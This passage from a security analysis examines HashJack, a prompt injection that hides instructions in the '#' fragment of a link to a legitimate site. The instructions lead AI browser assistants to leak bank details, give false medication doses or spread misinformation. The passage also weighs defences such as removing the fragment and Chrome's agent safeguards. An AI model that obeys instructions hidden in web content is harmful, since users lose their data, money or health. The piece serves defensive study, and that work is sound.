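The table below applies these rules to the six scenarios as if each had worked in Chrome. The judgements are inferences from the published wording, and Google has not ruled on each scenario.

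| Scenario | Chrome's rule on spoofs | Chrome's rules for AI features | AI reward rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Does not apply, since the user makes no mistaken decision | Probably qualifies as a leak | Probably qualifies as data theft |
| Malware guidance | Good case, if the user runs the program or opens remote login | Doubtful, since the user carries out the steps | Probably not |
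| Credential theft | Weak case, since the address bar shows the fake site's domain | Doubtful, since the user enters the password | Probably not; outside the phishing category |
| Callback phishing | Arguable, if the call leads the user to give up account access | Doubtful, since the user makes the call | Probably not; outside the phishing category |
| False medical doses | Probably not, since the harm is medical | Doubtful, despite the physical harm | No |
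| Misinformation | Probably not, since the harm is financial | Doubtful, despite the financial harm | No |

Google's decision was broadly consistent with its rules for AI, because only the exfiltration scenario clearly qualifies under them and Cato CTRL did not observe it in Gemini. The decision is harder to reconcile with Google's rule on spoofs, at least for the malware scenario. The false-dose scenario could do the most serious physical harm of the six, but it has one of the weakest cases for counting as a vulnerability, because these programmes were set up to find security flaws rather than dangerous advice.

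### Google's position since the disclosure

Simonovich told Help Net Security that he hoped Google would reconsider. There is no public sign that it has. Chromium's FAQ entry on fragments had not changed as of August 2026.

Google has worked on the wider problem of indirect prompt injection. In December 2025, Parker called it the primary new threat to agentic browsers, and Bawa (2026) reported in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that a team was building new protections against it. The summary is about agentic browsing and does not mention HashJack. Google may also have changed how Gemini handles fragments without announcing it. Outsiders could find out only by repeating Cato CTRL's tests on a current version of Chrome.

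## What HashJack shows about browsers that act for their users

### Origin and authorship

In a HashJack attack, the page comes from the site in the address bar, and the attacker wrote only the text after the "#". The page's origin identifies the server that supplied it but not the person who wrote the link, so a customer's good reasons for trusting a bank don't apply to the fragment in a link to its site.

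Comments and private messages create a similar mismatch, because strangers write them and the browser displays them as part of the site. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, describes an attack that began with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the assistant followed the instructions in the message and leaked contact names or snippets of other conversations. Instagram could at least scan or delete such a message, but a bank cannot do this with a fragment because the fragment never reaches its server.

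### Trust zones

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the language model. Each website the user visits is a separate zone containing the user's private data, and the external network is everything else, including attackers' sites. The firm also names four kinds of unsafe transfer between zones. The last column of the table below applies the firm's terms to Cato CTRL's findings.

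| Trail of Bits' term | What happens | In HashJack |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The fragment enters with the page's address |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The customer's bank details enter when the customer asks a question |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | Comet requests the attacker's address with the details filled in |
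| REV_CTX_IN | The chat context changes something on a website or in the browser, such as a login or the browsing history | Not in Cato CTRL's scenarios |

An injection alone can produce false statements. Trail of Bits used a text file on GitHub and a PDF to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommend a fictitious company. The text also included an instruction to hide the injection by describing the document as a guide to butterflies if the user asked for a summary. HashJack's false medication doses and invented share news work the same way.

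If the agent can also make outgoing requests, an attacker can collect whatever is already in the conversation, which may be nothing more sensitive than the user's name. The theft is serious when the conversation also contains private data. Most of the Trail of Bits attacks that stole such data had to make the agent fetch it from a site where the user was logged in. In the bank-loan example, the customer supplies at least some of the data by asking about an open page. Reading that page is the assistant's ordinary job, so a vendor can hardly forbid it. It is more practical to control the text the assistant receives and the requests it sends.

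### Removing the fragment

F5 recommends removing the fragment before the address reaches the model, which takes one line of code. In the bank-loan example, Comet would then receive the bank's page and the customer's question without the attacker's instruction. The change would also stop the other five scenarios, including those that only produce false text.

For sites like Gmail, the effect of removing the fragment depends on where the browser does it. If the browser removes it only from the copy of the address given to the model, the site still works, and the assistant loses little information because the page's text usually shows which message or screen is open. The assistant loses more when it receives only the title and address, or when the vendor's server fetches the page again, because without the fragment that server may load the site's front page. F5 also suggests clearing the fragment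 inside the browser in controlled environments, which would break such sites for automated agents that need to navigate them.

Removing the fragment also leaves gaps. An attacker could move the instruction to the query string, and deleting that too would remove much more useful information, since many sites use it to identify the page. Some sites might also copy the fragment into the page, for example in an error message that repeats an unknown address, and the attacker's words would then reach the model as page text. Both are inferences from how web addresses work, and Cato CTRL reported no tests of either.

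### Restricting the agent's requests

Trail of Bits' main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to AI agents. The browser would list the origins of all attachments and of all pages that the agent's tools load into a conversation, and would limit requests accordingly:

- If the list is empty, the agent may make any request.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may make requests only to that origin.
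- If it contains more than one, the agent may make no requests, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model.

If the page in the open tab counts, the list in the bank-loan example would contain only the bank. The browser would refuse Comet's request to the attacker's server, so the attacker would not receive the customer's details.

But this policy would treat the fragment as the bank's own text. The attacker's instruction could still lead the agent to act on the bank's website, such as by sending a message or starting a payment, because requests to the bank remain allowed. A stricter version could count the fragment as a separate source, but then even a harmless link to a heading would put two sources on the list and stop all requests.

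The policy would also rule out some useful tasks. Trail of Bits would allow web searches only while the list is empty, because results come from many sources and search terms can leak data. A customer on the bank's loan page could not have the assistant search for a better rate. The firm presents the policy as a long-term solution that needs more research.

Researchers have since studied the problem. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) examines checks based on origin labels in browsers that keep a history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses. A label would have the same weakness as the list unless the browser labelled the fragment separately. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examine a related protection, site isolation, in which the browser handles pages from different sites in separate processes. They point out that agents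 often have to work across sites to complete a task.

Trail of Bits' short-term measures include running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. How well this works depends on where the private data comes from. It would have stopped an agent from opening the user's email, but it would not protect bank details already in the chat context, because the attacker's server requires no login. Another measure is to show users the exact text that goes to the model. Trail of Bits expects people to approve long documents without reading them, but a preview might work better against HashJack because an instruction to send out an account number is short and conspicuous. The preview would have to include the page's URL.

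### Chrome's defences for agents

Parker describes Google's December 2025 design for agentic browsing in Chrome, which has several layers of defense beyond model training. These layers are meant for an agent that acts for its users, which Gemini in Chrome did not do when Cato CTRL tested it. The last column of this table is inference, because there appear to be no published tests of HashJack against these layers.

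| Layer | What it does | Likely effect in the bank-loan example |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | A separate model rejects proposed actions that do not serve the user's goal | Would probably reject the request, since a question about loans gives no reason to contact an unknown server |
| Agent Origin Sets | Limit the agent to sites relevant to the task, and separate those it may only read from those where it may also click and type | Would probably exclude the attacker's server but allow the bank |
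| Check on addresses written by the model | Allows only known, public addresses | Should block the request, since an address containing one customer's details is not publicly known |
| Confirmations | Ask the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, signs in with a saved password or takes a step such as making a payment | Would probably not help, since the request goes to a server that is unlikely to be on the list of sensitive sites |
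| Injection classifier | Checks every page for text aimed at the model and blocks actions based on it | Might block the request, if it also checks the address |

The check on addresses is the most dependable of these against the bank-loan attack, because it applies a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement. It would also make some less obvious leaks harder. For example, Trail of Bits got around lists of permitted sites by having an agent look up made-up Wikipedia subdomains that contained the stolen data, and those addresses would not be publicly known either.

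The User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about a proposed action, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. But a page's address is metadata, and an attacker can write part of it. If Chrome gave the critic the full address of the current page, the critic would also receive the fragment. Parker does not mention fragments but writes that the critic does not see unfiltered web content.

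Agent Origin Sets have the same weakness as Trail of Bits' policy, since the bank's site is relevant to the task and the fragment arrives in its URL. The first version was also simpler than the full design, tracking only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Confirmations would be more useful if an attacker tried to misuse the bank's own site. Chrome's agent tries to pause before a payment or a message and either asks permission or hands the step to the user.

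*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, gives Perplexity's Comet browser its highest autonomy rating and notes that Comet proceeds without the approval steps that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires for sensitive operations. The index found no documented containment measures for Comet beyond Perplexity's work against prompt injection. It also found no third-party testing, although Trail of Bits had audited the browser before its launch.

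Parker concedes that Google's classifier cannot flag everything, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem to solve once and move on from. Google's automated tests of the agent focus on social media posts and advertisements, which can reach many people, and on lasting harms such as financial transactions. The bank-loan attack does this kind of harm, but Parker does not list emailed links among the attack routes.

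As Parker describes them, all five layers control what the agent does, and none checks whether an answer is true. If a fragment makes the assistant display a false dose or a scammer's phone number, the critic has no action to reject and the origin rules have no request to block. Trail of Bits' extended same-origin policy does not block false text either, for the same reason. A vendor could also use an injection classifier to withhold suspicious answers, but Parker mentions only blocking actions. Of the defences considered here, only removing the fragment reliably keeps HashJack's false text out of the answer, and it does not stop false text that arrives by another route.

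### Company agents and login tokens

HashJack requires a person to open a link and then ask a question. F5 argues that businesses may face a greater risk because some of their AI agents process links automatically. An agent might sort incoming email, answer helpdesk requests or read workplace chat messages. If it puts the full address of each link into its prompt, an attacker only has to send a message. The agent may also have access to a customer database or tools for managing accounts.

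Fragments can travel further in such systems than in a browser. F5 notes that some server software splits a link into its parts and passes all of them, including the fragment, to logs or other internal programs. In one of its examples, the fragment is written as a command to delete a user account. This would be harder to exploit than it looks, since a well-built system does not run a command just because it appears in a link. The attacker would have to get the model to issue the command.

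F5 reached these conclusions by reasoning about how such agents work, without attacking one. The first part of the argument is plausible because Cato CTRL showed that models can follow instructions in a fragment when they receive the full address. It is unknown how many company agents pass fragments to their models.

Besides removing fragments, F5 recommends putting addresses in a separate part of the prompt and blocking those that contain imperative verbs or the names of internal tools. Blocking is weaker than removal because an attacker could avoid the filter by rephrasing an instruction as a statement ("customers normally receive..."). F5 also recommends that companies using Chrome switch off Gemini, since Google regards the behaviour as intended.

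Fragments can also contain users' secrets. When people sign in to one service with an account from another, some login systems return a token after the "#". A token is a string that temporarily proves the user's identity, and anyone who obtains it may be able to use the account until it expires. Putting it in the fragment keeps it out of the request to the website's server.

F5 warns that company agents may log these addresses or copy them to monitoring systems. A browser assistant that includes the full address in its context could similarly send the token to its vendor if the user asks a question while the token is still in the address bar. This could happen without an attacker, but the risk may be brief because tokens often expire quickly and many sites clear them from the address after login. Removing the fragment would prevent such a leak. No one appears to have demonstrated one from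 Comet, Copilot or Gemini.

### Prompt injection on the live web

Studies published in 2026 found many prompt injections on public websites but few serious attempts to steal data. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and added results from two search engines for internet-connected systems. They confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted the model's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content from automated collection or to expose bot visitors.

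Site operators wrote about 81 per cent of the injections found on their own sites in the crawl, while users' comments and posts accounted for less than 2 per cent. The origin therefore identified the author of most of these injections, which it does not do in HashJack.

The researchers also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, asking them to summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to HashJack's success rate, because most of the injections were crude orders to ignore previous instructions, while Cato CTRL wrote its prompts to fit the page and the user's likely question.

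Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning several monthly versions of the same public web archive. It found a few attempts at data theft, mostly unsophisticated, and no sign that attackers were using researchers' published techniques on a large scale. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not give the underlying counts. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that, in the same week, the security company Forcepoint published further evidence of real-world injections.

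Neither study was likely to find HashJack, because both searched archived web material for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. Simonovich's examples do not use those phrases. An attacker would also probably send a HashJack link by email or post it on social media, and Google's scan did not cover most social media.

The closest known real-world practice to HashJack also puts prompts in links, but for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies adding "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. A button opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses. Free tools make these buttons easy to add.

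These links carry the prompt in the query string and lead to the assistant's own website, so a security team can search for them by domain. Microsoft published queries for finding them, but these check only the query strings of links to AI services and would miss an instruction in the fragment of a link to a bank. The buttons still show that ordinary companies will hide instructions in links when they expect to profit from it.

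No public report describes a real attack that used HashJack. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks have happened, since a website's logs would not record the fragment and a victim might never connect a wrong answer with a link. The assistants' vendors are best placed to check, because their servers receive what the model reads.

### Later attacks on AI browsers

Researchers have since shown that other attacks work on both products on which HashJack failed. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX demonstrated BioShocking, an attack that led six AI browsers and extensions, including Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension, to hand over login credentials. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes BragJack, which Forever Security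 demonstrated in September. It showed that a malicious browser extension, once installed, could take over AI features in five products, including Claude's extension. Neither attack depended on a URL fragment, so removing fragments would not have prevented them.
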